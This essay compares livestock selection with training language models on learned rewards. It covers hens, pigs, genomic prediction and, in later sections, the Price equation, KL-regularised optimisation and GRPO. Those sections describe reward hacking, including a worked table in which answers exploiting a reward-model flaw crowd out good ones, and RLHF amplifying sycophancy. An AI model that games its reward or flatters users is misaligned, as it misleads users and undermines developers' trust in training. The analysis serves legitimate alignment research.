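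A farmer who compares whole cages would reject the gene. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) kept the daughters of each sire together in a shared cage and selected or rejected each family as a group. Between the second and sixth generations, annual mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%. Yearly egg production rose from 91 to 237 per hen housed, mainly because far more hens survived. By then, the selected hens in shared cages died no more often than unselected hens housed alone, whose mortality was 9.1%.

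Muir's hens are strong evidence that selecting whole groups can reduce deaths. They don't show that choosing the best individual layers had made hens aggressive, because Muir compared the group-selected line with unselected birds. Commercial hens provide some evidence that it did. *The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress* reports that more than 20 years of selection in one strain, the Dekalb XL, raised egg production significantly, while deaths from aggression and related behaviour rose about tenfold in hens with untrimmed beaks.

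*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes a more direct test in Japanese quail. Researchers restricted the birds' access to food and selected two lines for weight over 23 cycles. In one line, they considered only each bird's direct effect on its own weight. Those quail grew no heavier, and deaths rose by 0.32 per hatch. In the other line, they also counted each bird's effect on its cagemates, and weight rose by 0.52 grams per hatch. Both increases were only about twice their standard errors, so their size is uncertain.

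In *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) later used the same selection method on quail housed with relatives and quail housed at random. The birds housed with relatives had lower mortality (6.6% versus 8.5%), and their weight increased ten times as fast. An aggressive bird in a family cage injures birds that share many of its genes, which lowers the family's chance of selection.

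Selection for production does not always make animals more aggressive. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* cites a study in which selection for juvenile weight made poultry less aggressive, and another in which hens that used feed efficiently were calmer than inefficient ones. Fighting uses energy, so a bird benefits from it only when it gains more than it uses up.

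### Ten years in one pig population

Hidalgo and colleagues measured how heritabilities and genetic correlations changed in a commercial line of pigs from the American company Smithfield Premium Genetics. They had records from 2009 to 2018, including growth measurements for about 150,000 pigs, over 20,000 records for each fitness trait, and DNA data for 39,103 animals. They made separate estimates for overlapping three-year periods, except for the last period, which covered four years. The company began genomic selection in earnest around 2014.

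The table compares the first period with the last. The company wanted to increase every trait except the second measure of litter survival, which it wanted to lower. Each cell gives two correlations, one with each measure of growth.

| Trait | Heritability, 2009–2011 (%) | Heritability, 2015–2018 (%) | Correlation with growth, 2009–2011 | Correlation with growth, 2015–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
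| Prolificacy | 8.6 | 5.6 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.58, −0.50 |
| Litter survival, first measure | 7.8 | 7.2 | −0.27, −0.28 | −0.45, −0.45 |
| Litter survival, second measure | 11.4 | 7.6 | 0.14, 0.14 | 0.17, 0.18 |
| Growth, first measure | 35.1 | 16.5 | | |
| Growth, second measure | 35.9 | 16.5 | | |

Heritability fell by an average of about 25% for the fitness traits and 53% for growth. The negative correlations between growth and the fitness traits became more negative, while the positive ones stayed roughly stable. The positive correlations were also unfavourable, because a higher value of the second survival measure is worse, so all three fitness traits conflicted with growth at both the start and the end.

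Some of these changes depend on the method. When Hidalgo and colleagues left out the DNA data, heritability for growth fell by only about 27%, and it rose for prolificacy and the first survival measure. The correlations worsened even more, and the one between prolificacy and the first growth measure went from −0.28 to −0.73. They trusted the estimates with DNA more, because the company had used DNA to choose the animals and an analysis without it ignores part of that selection.

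In the analysis that used DNA, the genetic covariances between growth and fitness stayed about the same while the genetic variance in growth shrank. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so it becomes stronger when either standard deviation falls and the covariance doesn't change. If the genetic variance in growth halves and nothing else changes, a correlation of −0.31 becomes −0.44.

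The correlated response depends on the covariance, so a more negative correlation of this kind doesn't make fertility decline faster. Selecting for growth alone with the same intensity would reduce prolificacy about as much per generation as before. But it would produce only half as much growth, so prolificacy would fall twice as much for each extra gram.

Selection on growth alone should have weakened the correlations. Hidalgo and colleagues note that the company selected on several traits, and they cite a theoretical study by Itoh (1991), which found that selecting on several traits always moves genetic correlations in an undesirable direction. In the example with A and B, the covariance falls as A loses variance. In the pigs, the weakening of the existing negative covariance may have offset that fall, but the study could not separate the two effects.

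Among the traits the company was trying to improve, the pigs' average genetic merit rose for prolificacy and the first survival measure and changed little for the second survival measure. Growth kept improving as fast as before, probably because more DNA data made selection more accurate. The study covers one line and has no unselected line for comparison, so it can't show how common such changes are.

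### Warnings from the breeding industry

Misztal and Lourenco (2024), in *Potential negative effects of genomic selection*, argue that similar changes may be harming other populations. Genomic selection speeds up both progress in the traits breeders select for and the correlated decline in traits they neglect. For decades, better feed, housing and veterinary care made up for some of the genetic decline in fitness. Those improvements have not sped up, so the animals' actual health and fertility may now start to fall.

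Their evidence that this is already happening consists largely of what they call unofficial reports. In a 2023 talk, *Positive and Negative Impacts of Genomic Selection*, they listed informal reports from the industry of:

- lower sow survival in pigs
- worse feet and legs in beef cattle
- short teats, more calf deaths and greater sensitivity to heat in dairy cattle
- weaker disease resistance in several species

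They gave no figures for these problems. Breeders may notice trouble before researchers can measure it, but they may also blame genomic selection for problems caused by feed, disease or inbreeding. The evidence for heat sensitivity is stronger. A 2001 study that combined milk records with weather data found a genetic correlation of about −0.4 between milk yield and heat tolerance, so selection for yield should have been making cows more sensitive to heat well before genomic selection began.

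Misztal and Lourenco expect more trouble in pigs and chickens than in dairy cattle, because breeders have less information about fitness in those species. They estimate that there is about one fertility record for every performance record in cattle, one for every 15 in pigs and one for every 200 in laying hens. In an example with 1,000 sows per generation and 15 piglets per sow, genomic selection improved growth by 0.65 standard deviations per generation but reduced the number of piglets born dead by only 0.02 standard deviations. With enough records, they add, genomic selection can improve fitness traits too, and dairy cows' fertility has recovered since breeders began to select for it.

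Breeders need up-to-date genetic correlations to catch a decline early, but the usual methods are too slow for populations with hundreds of thousands of DNA-tested animals. Misztal and Gowane therefore developed a faster method. They predict the merit of a new generation from the records of the previous two and check how well the predictions match the new animals' own records. They calculate heritabilities from the strength of that match, and genetic correlations by using predictions for one trait to forecast another.

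Misztal and Gowane tested the method on simulated animals, selecting the best 13 males and 10,000 females for production in each generation. The heritability of production fell from 0.40 to 0.33 over six generations, most likely because of the Bulmer effect. The genetic correlation between production and fitness also fell, by about 0.1 per generation, but they had built that decline into the simulation by defining fitness as an unrelated trait minus a share of production that grew each generation. The simulation therefore shows that the method can detect a worsening correlation, but it provides no evidence that selection causes one.

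In *Genetic parameters via predictivity in large populations under strong genomic selection*, Gowane, Hidalgo and colleagues (2026) extended the test to ten generations of up to 100,000 animals each. Fitness deteriorated as production rose, again because they had programmed the correlation between the two to worsen. They also programmed a second production trait to become more correlated with the first, and it improved without direct selection. The method tracked both correlations closely and took less than an hour for each set of three generations, so large breeding companies could use it to check whether the correlation between production and fitness is worsening in their own animals as it did in the pigs.

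## What happens when breeders select on a learned prediction?

Breeders of all the major farm species now choose many parents by genomic selection, in which a statistical model predicts an animal's genetic merit from its DNA. By March 2025, the American dairy database alone held DNA results for more than 10 million animals, according to Gowane and colleagues. The farmer in the earlier examples selected birds on their own weight, whereas genomic selection relies on a fitted model's predictions, which can be wrong in ways that a scale's readings can't.

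### From DNA to predicted merit

To use genomic selection, the chicken farmer first needs a reference group of birds that have both a weight record and a DNA test. The test reads thousands of markers, places on the chromosomes where birds often differ by a single DNA letter. Most markers don't affect weight themselves, but some lie close to genes that do, and birds tend to inherit the two together. Wolc, Zhao and colleagues (2015), in *Response and inbreeding from a genomic selection experiment in layer chickens*, simulated selection in laying hens with a typical model:

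y = μ + Σ xⱼgⱼ + e

Here y is a bird's record, μ is the average of its generation, and xⱼ is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) that the bird carries of one version of marker j. The effect of each copy is gⱼ, and e covers everything else. Once the farmer has estimated the effects, a newly hatched chick's predicted merit is Σ xⱼgⱼ, which the farmer can calculate from the chick's DNA without weighing it.

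The reference group usually has far fewer birds than markers, so many sets of marker effects would fit the records equally well. Breeders therefore use methods that pull the estimates towards zero. Some methods give every marker a small effect, while others assume that most markers have none.

The accuracy of a prediction, r, is the correlation between predicted and true genetic merit. The response to selection is

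R = i r σ_A

where σ_A is the genetic standard deviation. If the farmer selects on each bird's own weight, r is the square root of the heritability, and the formula becomes the breeder's equation. With a heritability of 0.4, r is 0.63 and the heaviest fifth of the flock gives a response of 112 grams. A prediction with an accuracy of 0.83 would give 147 grams at the same selection intensity, and the farmer could choose the parents on the day they hatch.

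Genomic selection is the closest breeding practice to training on a learned reward. In both cases, people fit a model to a limited set of judged examples and then select on its scores for examples that nobody has judged. Selection then changes the kind of examples the model scores. The chicks of the chosen birds carry combinations of markers that were rare in the reference group, and a language model in training starts writing answers unlike those that people ranked.

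Both methods can also fail in two ways. The farmer's model may predict weight badly, and weight may be a poor guide to how profitable the flock is. A reward model may predict people's preferences badly, and people may prefer answers that don't serve the developer's goal. Research on genomic selection has mostly measured the first kind of failure, inaccurate prediction.

### Why predictions lose accuracy

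Geneticists at first hoped they could fit a model once and then stop recording the trait. *Persistence of genomic estimated breeding values and impact of missing records* (Hollifield, 2021) traces this optimism to a 2001 simulation in which accuracy fell only from 0.84 to 0.72 over five generations without new records. But that simulation involved no selection, and a few major genes produced most of the genetic variance.

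A model partly learns which families are heavy, and this information quickly becomes less useful for prediction. An animal shares half of its genes with a parent but only a quarter with a grandparent. The accuracy of a prediction that uses only the pedigree should therefore be multiplied by √0.5 each generation, a fall of about 29%. *Persistence of accuracy of genomic estimated breeding values over generations* (Wolc, Arango and colleagues, 2011) found this rate of decline in pedigree predictions for laying hens, and found that predictions from DNA stayed accurate for longer.

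Markers also become separated from the genes they tag, because paired chromosomes exchange pieces when an animal makes eggs or sperm. After ten generations, 90% of the association between a marker and a gene remains if they separate in 1% of eggs and sperm, but only 35% remains if they separate in 10%. One remedy is to include the genes themselves in the model, which *Incorporating information of causal variants in genomic prediction* tested in a simulated livestock population. Including genes that explained 80% of the genetic variance slowed the loss of accuracy in one of four prediction methods, while including genes that explained 5% made no difference.

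Selection lowers accuracy even if every estimated effect stays correct. With an accuracy of 0.83, the prediction accounts for 0.83², or 69%, of the genetic variance. Choosing the top fifth of birds by prediction removes 78% of the variance in predicted merit, but none of the variance the prediction doesn't account for, so accuracy among the chosen parents falls to 0.57. Each chick inherits a random half of each parent's gene copies, which restores much of the lost variance and brings accuracy back up to about 0.76.

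If the farmer keeps selecting this way, the Bulmer effect eventually lowers the response by about 25%, compared with 18% when the farmer selected on the birds' own weights. The 25% reduction does not depend on the model's initial accuracy. Misztal and colleagues report reductions of 22% to 27% for selection on predicted merit, depending on the selection intensity.

Epistasis, in which a gene's effect depends on other genes, can make the estimated effects wrong. Suppose that version B of one gene adds 10 grams to birds that carry version c of another gene, but takes 5 grams off birds that carry version C. When 20% of the flock carries C, B adds an average of 7 grams, and the model estimates a positive effect for it. If selection then raises C to 80%, B reduces weight by an average of 2 grams. A model fitted to the old records will still predict higher weights for birds that carry B.

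### Fifty generations in a simulation

Yvonne Wientjes and colleagues studied all these processes together in *The long-term effects of genomic selection* (2022). They simulated a livestock population with 2,000 varying genes for a single trait and 20,000 markers. In each generation, each of 100 pairs of parents had ten offspring, and the best 20% of each sex became the next parents. They simulated every combination of genes and selection method 20 times, for 50 generations each time.

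In the simplest version of the simulation, the effects of genes added up. A second version included dominance, in which an animal with one copy of each of two gene variants is not halfway between animals with two copies of one variant and animals with two copies of the other. A third also included interactions between genes, arranged in a network copied from yeast, in which 90% of the genes interacted with at least one other.

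Wientjes and colleagues compared five ways of choosing parents: at random, by each animal's own record, by a pedigree prediction, and by two genomic predictions, one of which included the animal's own record. They refitted the predictions every generation, using records from the previous three. The table gives approximate accuracies in the first generation and the state of the population after 50 generations.

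| Basis of selection | Starting accuracy, additive genes | Starting accuracy, interacting genes | Genetic variance left, additive genes | Correlation of gene effects with those at the start, interacting genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genomic prediction with own record | 0.83 | 0.72 | under 20% | 0.45 |
| Genomic prediction without own record | 0.70 | 0.59 | under 20% | 0.47 |
| Pedigree prediction with own record | 0.74 | 0.63 | 25% | 0.51 |
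| Own record alone | 0.62 | 0.51 | 40% | 0.65 |
| Random choice | none | none | nearly all | 0.95 |

Genomic prediction with own records always produced the fastest early gains. After 50 generations, it was still slightly ahead with additive genes, but selection on own records alone had overtaken it with interacting genes. Genomic prediction without own records started out more accurate than selection on own records but ended behind it in all three versions.

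An animal's own record is a noisy guide to its genes, but it reflects their current effects, whereas a prediction relies partly on their effects in earlier generations. Wientjes and colleagues measured how much this matters by scoring the animals of generation 50 with the true gene effects of earlier generations. Under genomic selection with interacting genes, scores based on the effects from one generation earlier correlated 0.95 with the animals' true merit. With effects from three generations earlier, the correlation was 0.87, so even a model that had been perfect then would have had an accuracy of only 0.87 by generation 50. Under selection on own records, that correlation was higher, at 0.97, because gene frequencies changed more slowly.

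A breeder could easily overlook these interactions at the start. They generated about half of the variation in the animals' total genetic merit, but standard methods would attribute only 5% of the genetic variance to them. Most of their influence appeared as ordinary additive effects, which held only while the frequencies of the other genes stayed the same. A model can therefore predict well in the population it was fitted to even though its estimates will not hold after selection.

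Selection on predictions also removed more genetic variation. After 50 generations of genomic selection with own records, the number of genes that still varied had fallen by 42%, compared with 20% under selection on own records alone. Accurate selection changes gene frequencies faster. Genomic models also tend to underestimate the effects of rare versions of genes, because they pull uncertain estimates towards zero, which affects rare versions most. A follow-up, described in Wageningen University & Research's *Genomic selection* (2023), found that selection on predictions fixed more unfavourable versions than selection on own records did. Some of these lay close to a favourable version and spread along with it, which is called hitchhiking.

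In the simulation, selecting on pedigree predictions lost almost as much genetic variation as selecting on DNA models, so the loss is not peculiar to DNA models. Yet breeders used pedigree predictions for decades without exhausting the genetic variation in their herds. Wientjes and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated populations lost more variance than real ones usually do. They suggest that each gene may have had too large an effect. The simulated genome was also only about a third as long as that of typical livestock, which may have made neighbouring genes harder to separate.

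The disadvantage of genomic prediction after 50 generations also depended on the prediction model. When the researchers added dominance effects to the model, genomic selection achieved the same total gain with interacting genes as selection on the animals' own records. The researchers also compared the methods over generations instead of years. Genomic selection has shortened generations in dairy cattle, so in practice it could stay ahead for longer.

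Evidence from commercial broilers is mixed. *Genetic Variance Estimation over Time in Broiler Breeding Programmes* reports no overall loss of variance over 23 years, but that period includes selection before DNA testing. Misztal and Gowane cite two other studies that detected rapid changes in broilers under genomic selection, similar to those in the Smithfield pigs.

### How quickly real predictions become outdated

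Researchers can't observe true merit in real animals, so they estimate accuracy indirectly. They withhold the records of later generations, predict those animals' merit, and correlate the predictions with the records. They then divide the correlation by the square root of the heritability, because even a perfect genetic prediction could not account for the environment's effect on a record.

In their 2011 study of laying hens, Wolc and colleagues measured how accurately a model predicted 16 traits, including egg weight and shell colour. Average accuracy was 0.43 in the first generation after the reference group and 0.33 in the second. When they added the first generation's records and refitted the model, accuracy in the second generation rose to 0.49. Refitting more than recovered the lost accuracy because it also gave the model more data. They recommend refitting in every generation.

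Hollifield studied pigs from Smithfield, the company where growth and fitness traits had come into sharper conflict. A model fitted to the first four generations predicted growth with an accuracy of 0.55 in the fifth generation and 0.42 in the ninth. For a trait related to prolificacy, accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.22. That trait was less heritable and had about a sixth as many records. A breeder who stopped updating the model would therefore lose about half of its accuracy for prolificacy but only a quarter for growth, so selection would increasingly favour growth even if the breeder kept the same weights for the two traits.

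In *Changes in genetic parameters and accuracy of genomic selection*, Hidalgo Moreno found that predictions for commercial broilers were 36% less accurate in the grandchildren of the reference birds than in their children, and 40% less accurate in the great-grandchildren. A second way of estimating accuracy gave losses of 14% and 16%. By both estimates, nearly all of the loss occurred in a single generation. This suggests that accuracy fell mostly because the birds were less closely related to the reference birds, since changing gene effects and the separation of markers from genes should reduce accuracy more gradually.

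Some predictions stay accurate for much longer. In the hens, predictions for traits that seemed to depend on few genes still had accuracies of 0.43 to 0.52 after five generations, depending on the method, compared with about 0.23 for traits that seemed to depend on many. *Mixture models detect large effect QTL better than GBLUP* examined a trait with one gene of large effect. Models that assumed most markers had no effect still explained 10% of the variation in the records seven generations after the reference group, while models that gave every marker an effect explained 4%.

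### How much refitting helps

Refitting the model preserved most of its accuracy in Wolc and colleagues' 2015 simulation of laying hens. Accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.34 over four years, or eight generations, when they kept the original model, but was still 0.73 at the end when they refitted it every generation with the records of 300 more hens. The simulation had no gene interactions, so it may overstate how well refitting would work in real hens.

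Breeders may not need to keep all their old data. In the broilers, a model fitted to the latest two years of records predicted as well as one fitted to five, but this was a weak test because the three discarded years included no DNA tests. *Efficiency of Recurrent Genomic Selection in Panmictic Populations* cites a study of two Korean pig breeds that also recommended continual updating but found that breeders may not have to keep every old DNA test.

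In the hen simulation, inbreeding rose faster with refitting, by 0.89% per generation compared with 0.69% without it. Records from close relatives make the predictions for brothers and sisters more alike, so the breeder more often selects several from one family.

Refitting also changes the scores of animals that have no new records. Hidalgo Moreno followed a year of monthly updates for American Angus cattle. Among animals without new records, predicted merit for weaning weight changed by an average of 0.10 genetic standard deviations over the year, and by at most 0.75. Misztal and colleagues report that such changes have caused a "crisis of confidence" among breeders, who may pay heavily for a top-ranked bull and then see him drop in the next evaluation. They advise breeders to select groups of animals rather than rely on any single one.

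### Traits outside the prediction

The simulation by Wientjes and colleagues shows how selection changes a prediction of one trait, but not whether that trait remains a good guide to the breeder's true goal. Every chosen pair had ten offspring, no matter how inbred or unhealthy real animals with the same history might have been, so the simulation leaves out the conflict between production and fitness.

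Real breeding programmes select on an index of many traits and sometimes change the weights. According to Wageningen University & Research, Wientjes expects an index to reduce the pressure on each gene without changing how the selection methods rank. This expectation covers changes in gene frequency, but not what happens to traits that the index omits or the model predicts badly.

Wolc and colleagues' 2015 study also included a real experiment that provides some evidence on such traits. The researchers split a commercial line of brown-egg hens in two and selected both halves on the same index of 16 traits for three years. They used pedigree predictions that included the hens' own records for one half, and genomic predictions refitted each generation for the other. They also bred the genomic half twice as fast and from fewer parents.

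The genomic line improved more than the pedigree line on most traits, and gained about twice as much in egg weight and yolk weight. The index was meant to raise the rate of saleable eggs per day in both lines, but the rate rose in the pedigree line and fell in the genomic line. The genomic hens laid more eggs in total, but 5.7% of their eggs had defects, compared with 4.0% in the pedigree line. The genomic line also ended up more inbred (4.1% against 2.6%), although the researchers had designed the two programmes to produce the same rate of inbreeding per year.

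There was only one line of each kind, so chance could account for part of the difference. The researchers also point out that they had the hens' own laying records when they chose parents in the pedigree line, but had to rely on the prediction in the genomic line. The faster schedule meant breeding from very young hens, which favoured early maturity. A hen that had not yet started to lay could not leave chicks, whatever her predicted merit. By the end, the genomic hens laid their first egg at 141 days old, four days earlier than the others.

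## Does training on a reward follow the same equations as selection?

Training on a learned reward resembles genomic selection and largely follows the same equations. What a developer can learn from breeders depends on this match. But the equations do not imply that variation must run out, or that selecting on a proxy must eventually harm the true goal, because each of these outcomes needs a further cause.

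### The Price equation

In 1970, the population geneticist George Price published an equation that splits any change in an average into two parts:

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ)

Here θ is a trait, θ̄ is its average, and w is the number of offspring an individual leaves, divided by the average number. The first term is the change caused by individuals with some trait values leaving more offspring than others. The second is the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents, with more weight on parents that leave more offspring.

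In the chicken flock with a heritability of 0.3, the farmer breeds from the heaviest fifth, so w is 5 for each chosen bird and 0 for the rest. The covariance between w and weight is 280 grams, which is the selection differential. The chicks weigh 196 grams less than their parents on average, so the second term is −196 grams. The sum is 84 grams, the same as the breeder's equation gives.

Price's equation holds for any population because it only rearranges the definition of an average. For the same reason, it predicts nothing until someone supplies the values of w. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives from it a formula that covers both natural selection and most algorithms for training neural networks:

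Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

In this formula, θ is a list of traits or, for a neural network, a list of weights. The force, f, is the slope of performance with respect to each trait or weight. The metric, M, is a table of numbers that converts the force into a change in θ, and the same force can change θ a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another. The bias, b, covers other systematic changes, such as the tendency of some algorithms to keep moving in the same direction as before, and ξ is random noise.

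The equations for selection and gradient training both contain the term Mf, but M has a different source in each. In a breeding population, M contains the variances and covariances of the traits, so selection cannot change a trait that does not vary. In network training, the algorithm determines M. Plain gradient descent treats all directions alike, while Adam, a popular alternative, rescales each weight's steps according to its past gradients. Frank shows that the formula still applies when the population is a single set of weights.

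Training can therefore improve a single network, whereas selection cannot improve a flock of genetically identical hens. If training on a reward uses up any variation, it must be variation in the model's answers, which the algorithm compares to estimate the force.

### Reweighting a model's answers

The possible answers to a prompt form a population in which each answer's share is its probability. Suppose the developer maximises the average reward minus a penalty of 1/β per unit of KL divergence, and the network can produce any distribution over answers. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that exactly one policy is then best. This policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. When β is 1, the ratio of an answer's probability to that of an answer scoring one point lower grows by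 a factor of about 2.7. A larger β means a weaker penalty and stronger optimization.

When β rises slightly, an answer's probability grows at a relative rate of r − r̄, where r̄ is the policy's current average reward. Answers that score above average gain share and the others lose it. To find the effect on some other score u, such as the true score, one multiplies each answer's change in probability by its u and adds up the results. This gives two rates of change per unit of β:

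average proxy score: Var(r)

average true score: Cov(r, u)

The variance and covariance are calculated under the current policy, so they can change as β rises. Both rates come from the first term of the Price equation. The second term is zero here because an answer's score stays the same as the answer becomes more common. In breeding, the second term is not zero, because chicks do not inherit all of their parents' extra weight.

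If the proxy equals the true score plus an independent error with the same variance as the true score, the covariance between the proxy and the true score is half the proxy's variance, and the true score rises half as fast as the proxy. If the proxy is instead the best possible estimate of the true score from the available information, the true score at first rises as fast as the proxy, according to the formulas in *Steered Not Stirred* (2026).

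The same reweighting describes many generations of selection. In *Universal statistics of selected values*, Smerlak and Youssef (2016) consider a population in which each type's share is multiplied every generation in proportion to its number of offspring, w. After t generations, each type's share has grown in proportion to w^t, which equals e^(βr) when β is t and the reward r is the logarithm of w.

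The covariance rule also applies to behaviour that nobody intended to reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use it to study a model's tendency to agree with users' false beliefs. Weak optimization increases this tendency whenever agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. The size of the shift also depends on p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability of agreeing, so the shift is small for a model that almost always corrects the user. In experiments with several models and datasets, the gap in reward predicted whether agreement rose or fell.

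Actual training only approximates this reweighting. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that a method called the natural policy gradient exactly reproduces it if every answer has its own adjustable number. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) points out that ordinary gradient ascent does not, because it also multiplies the change to each answer's number by that answer's current probability. If a prompt has two possible answers and the better one has a probability of 1%, that answer gains share about 25 times more slowly than it would at 50% under reweighting, and about 640 times more slowly under ordinary gradient ascent. Rare good answers therefore spread even more slowly in training than rare good gene versions do in a flock. In a real network, answers also share weights, so a change made for one prompt can alter the answers to others.

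### When scores follow a bell curve

Suppose the starting policy's rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Multiplying a bell curve by e^(βr) slides it upwards by βσ² and leaves its width unchanged. The KL divergence is K = ½β²σ², so

gain in average reward = βσ² = σ√(2K)

K is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If the proxy and the true score have a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the true score rises by ρ√(2K) of its own standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5, a divergence of 8 nats raises the proxy by four standard deviations and the true score by two. The covariance between the two scores stays the same as K grows, so a true score that starts out positively correlated with the proxy never falls.

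Under these assumptions, every unit of β brings the same gain, however large β already is, just as every generation does in an infinitely large population under the infinitesimal model. Even the Bulmer effect is missing, because e^(βr) keeps favouring the best answers over the merely good ones. When the farmer keeps the heaviest fifth, the flock becomes more uniform because the cut-off treats all the birds above it alike. Best-of-n works more like a cut-off, and the best of ten scores from a bell curve has only about a third of the variance of a single score.

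A graph of reward against KL divergence would flatten anyway, so a developer who sees the curve flatten can't conclude that the policy is running out of variety. The first standard deviation of gain takes 0.5 nats, the second another 1.5 and the third another 2.5. The early part of the curve has this shape for almost any distribution of rewards, because K is approximately half the variance times β² when β is small. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) also gives this formula.

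*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that when scores follow a bell curve, no policy can raise the average score by more than σ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and K is the policy's divergence from the original policy in nats. Best-of-n comes close to this limit. Choosing the best of 16 answers produces a divergence of 1.84 nats, which limits the gain to 1.92 standard deviations, and the actual average gain is 1.77.

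They also derive a limit for learned rewards. If developers fit the reward to M comparisons between answers, and each answer has probability q of being relevant to the prompt, the true score can rise by at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2qM)). When qM is 1,000, the limit is 3.9 standard deviations, and a hundred times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.9. The proof treats the answers' true scores as independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. These figures therefore do not apply directly to real reward models, which generalise between similar answers as genomic predictions generalise between relatives.

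The assumption that scores follow a bell curve becomes doubtful under heavy optimization. After a gain of six standard deviations, the starting policy would equal or beat the trained policy's typical score only about once in a billion tries. Nobody can sample enough answers to check whether the bell curve holds that far out.

### When the true score falls

The true score can fall only if its covariance with the proxy becomes negative under the trained policy, and independent error cannot cause this. If the proxy is r = u + e, where u is the true score and the error e is independent of u, then the weight exp(βr) factors into exp(βu) and exp(βe). Reweighting therefore leaves u and e independent, so the covariance between the proxy and the true score equals the variance of the true score, which is never negative.

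Independent error can still make optimization useless. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors, such as those that follow a bell curve, from heavy-tailed ones, in which extreme values are much more common. If the errors are light-tailed and the true score has no upper bound, weakening the KL penalty can raise the true score as far as the developer likes. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average reward by occasionally giving an answer with an enormous error, which barely changes the KL divergence and does not raise the true score.

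Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. Their samples of 16,000 and 30,000 sequences reach only about four standard deviations above the average. They also expect errors in practice to depend on the true score.

Dependence between the two can cause a reversal even if it affects very few answers. Suppose one in a thousand of a policy's answers exploits a flaw in the reward model and gets a proxy score of 4 but a true score of 0. The rest are split about evenly between poor answers, which score 0 on both measures, and good answers, which score 1 on both.

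| β | Share of exploits (%) | Average proxy score | Average true score | Variance of proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 41.6 | 2.18 | 0.51 | 2.42 |
| 3 | 93.9 | 3.81 | 0.06 | 0.53 |

Both scores rise at first because good answers displace poor ones and exploits are still rare. The exploits then displace the good answers too. Meanwhile, the variance of the proxy score increases about ninefold, just as the variance of a trait increases when a rare gene version that affects it spreads through a flock. The proxy score therefore improves fastest while the exploits are taking over. A developer who had read 100 answers before training would have had a 90% chance of seeing no exploits.

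Where the proxy errs therefore matters more than how often it errs. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) calculates that if a proxy ranks the best answers in reverse order and the rest correctly, performance looks acceptable at a small KL divergence but collapses as the divergence grows. Shapira and colleagues likewise show that strong optimization can favor answers that agree with the user over answers that correct the user, even if the agreeing answers score worse on average, as long as a few of them score extremely high.

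In a breeding population, selection can be too strong even when the only flaw in the proxy is noise. Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues (2025), in *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest*, simulated 100,000 asexual organisms whose measured trait equalled their genetic merit plus random noise. Choosing fewer parents sped up genetic progress only up to a threshold. Beyond it, lucky individuals crowded out those with the best genes, and progress slowed. A developer might see something similar when training on very few answers with a noisy reward, but the result would be slower improvement, not the reversal in the table.

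### Pass-or-fail rewards

Variance does run out when scores have a maximum, because the answers have less room to differ as their average score approaches it. Smerlak and Youssef found that the spread then shrinks in inverse proportion to t, the total amount of selection, so doubling t halves the remaining distance to the maximum.

This is hard to predict from the starting variance. Smerlak and Youssef also simulated three populations of a million values with the same mean and variance but differently shaped tails. Growth slowed in one, stayed steady in the second and sped up in the third, until each population came close to the highest values it contained. Robertson had made a similar point about genetic variance.

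The simplest bounded reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, as when a program checks the answer to a mathematical problem. If p is the pass rate, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p), which is also how fast p rises per unit of β. Raising β by about 2.2 takes the pass rate from 50% to 90%. A similar increase then takes it only to 99%, and another to 99.9%. As a favourable gene version approaches fixation, its spread slows in the same way.

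This problem is more abrupt in practice, because developers have to estimate the slope from a few sampled answers. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all the answers pass or all fail, the rewards are equal and the model has no difference to learn from. If each answer passes with probability p, this happens in a group of G answers with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G.

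| Pass rate (%) | Reward variance | No signal from 8 answers (%) | No signal from 64 answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.8 | under 0.1 |
| 90 | 0.09 | 43 | 0.1 |
| 99 | 0.0099 | 92 | 53 |
| 99.9 | 0.001 | 99 | 94 |

In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) applied this formula to 215,608 mathematical problems, using the pass rates of an 8-billion-parameter model. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no signal. Larger groups would lower that share, but 11% would give no signal at any group size, because the model had solved them in either all or none of its 64 recorded attempts.

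In a real training run with groups of eight, *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no signal in 58.8% of 16,882 steps. This share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late, so the signal became somewhat scarcer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical report on such training, recommends recording the share from the first step, because learning can stop while other measurements still look healthy.

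The signal can be missing even when the model has not mastered the problem. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports that in five GRPO runs, 68% of groups on prompts classed as unlearnable gave no signal, compared with 21% on easy prompts. The signal can also be missing when the answers differ, as when eight correct proofs follow eight different routes. Smerlak and Youssef note that selection likewise stops when all types leave equally many descendants, however different they are in other ways. A developer can restore the signal by switching to harder problems or giving partial credit, without making the answers more varied beforehand.

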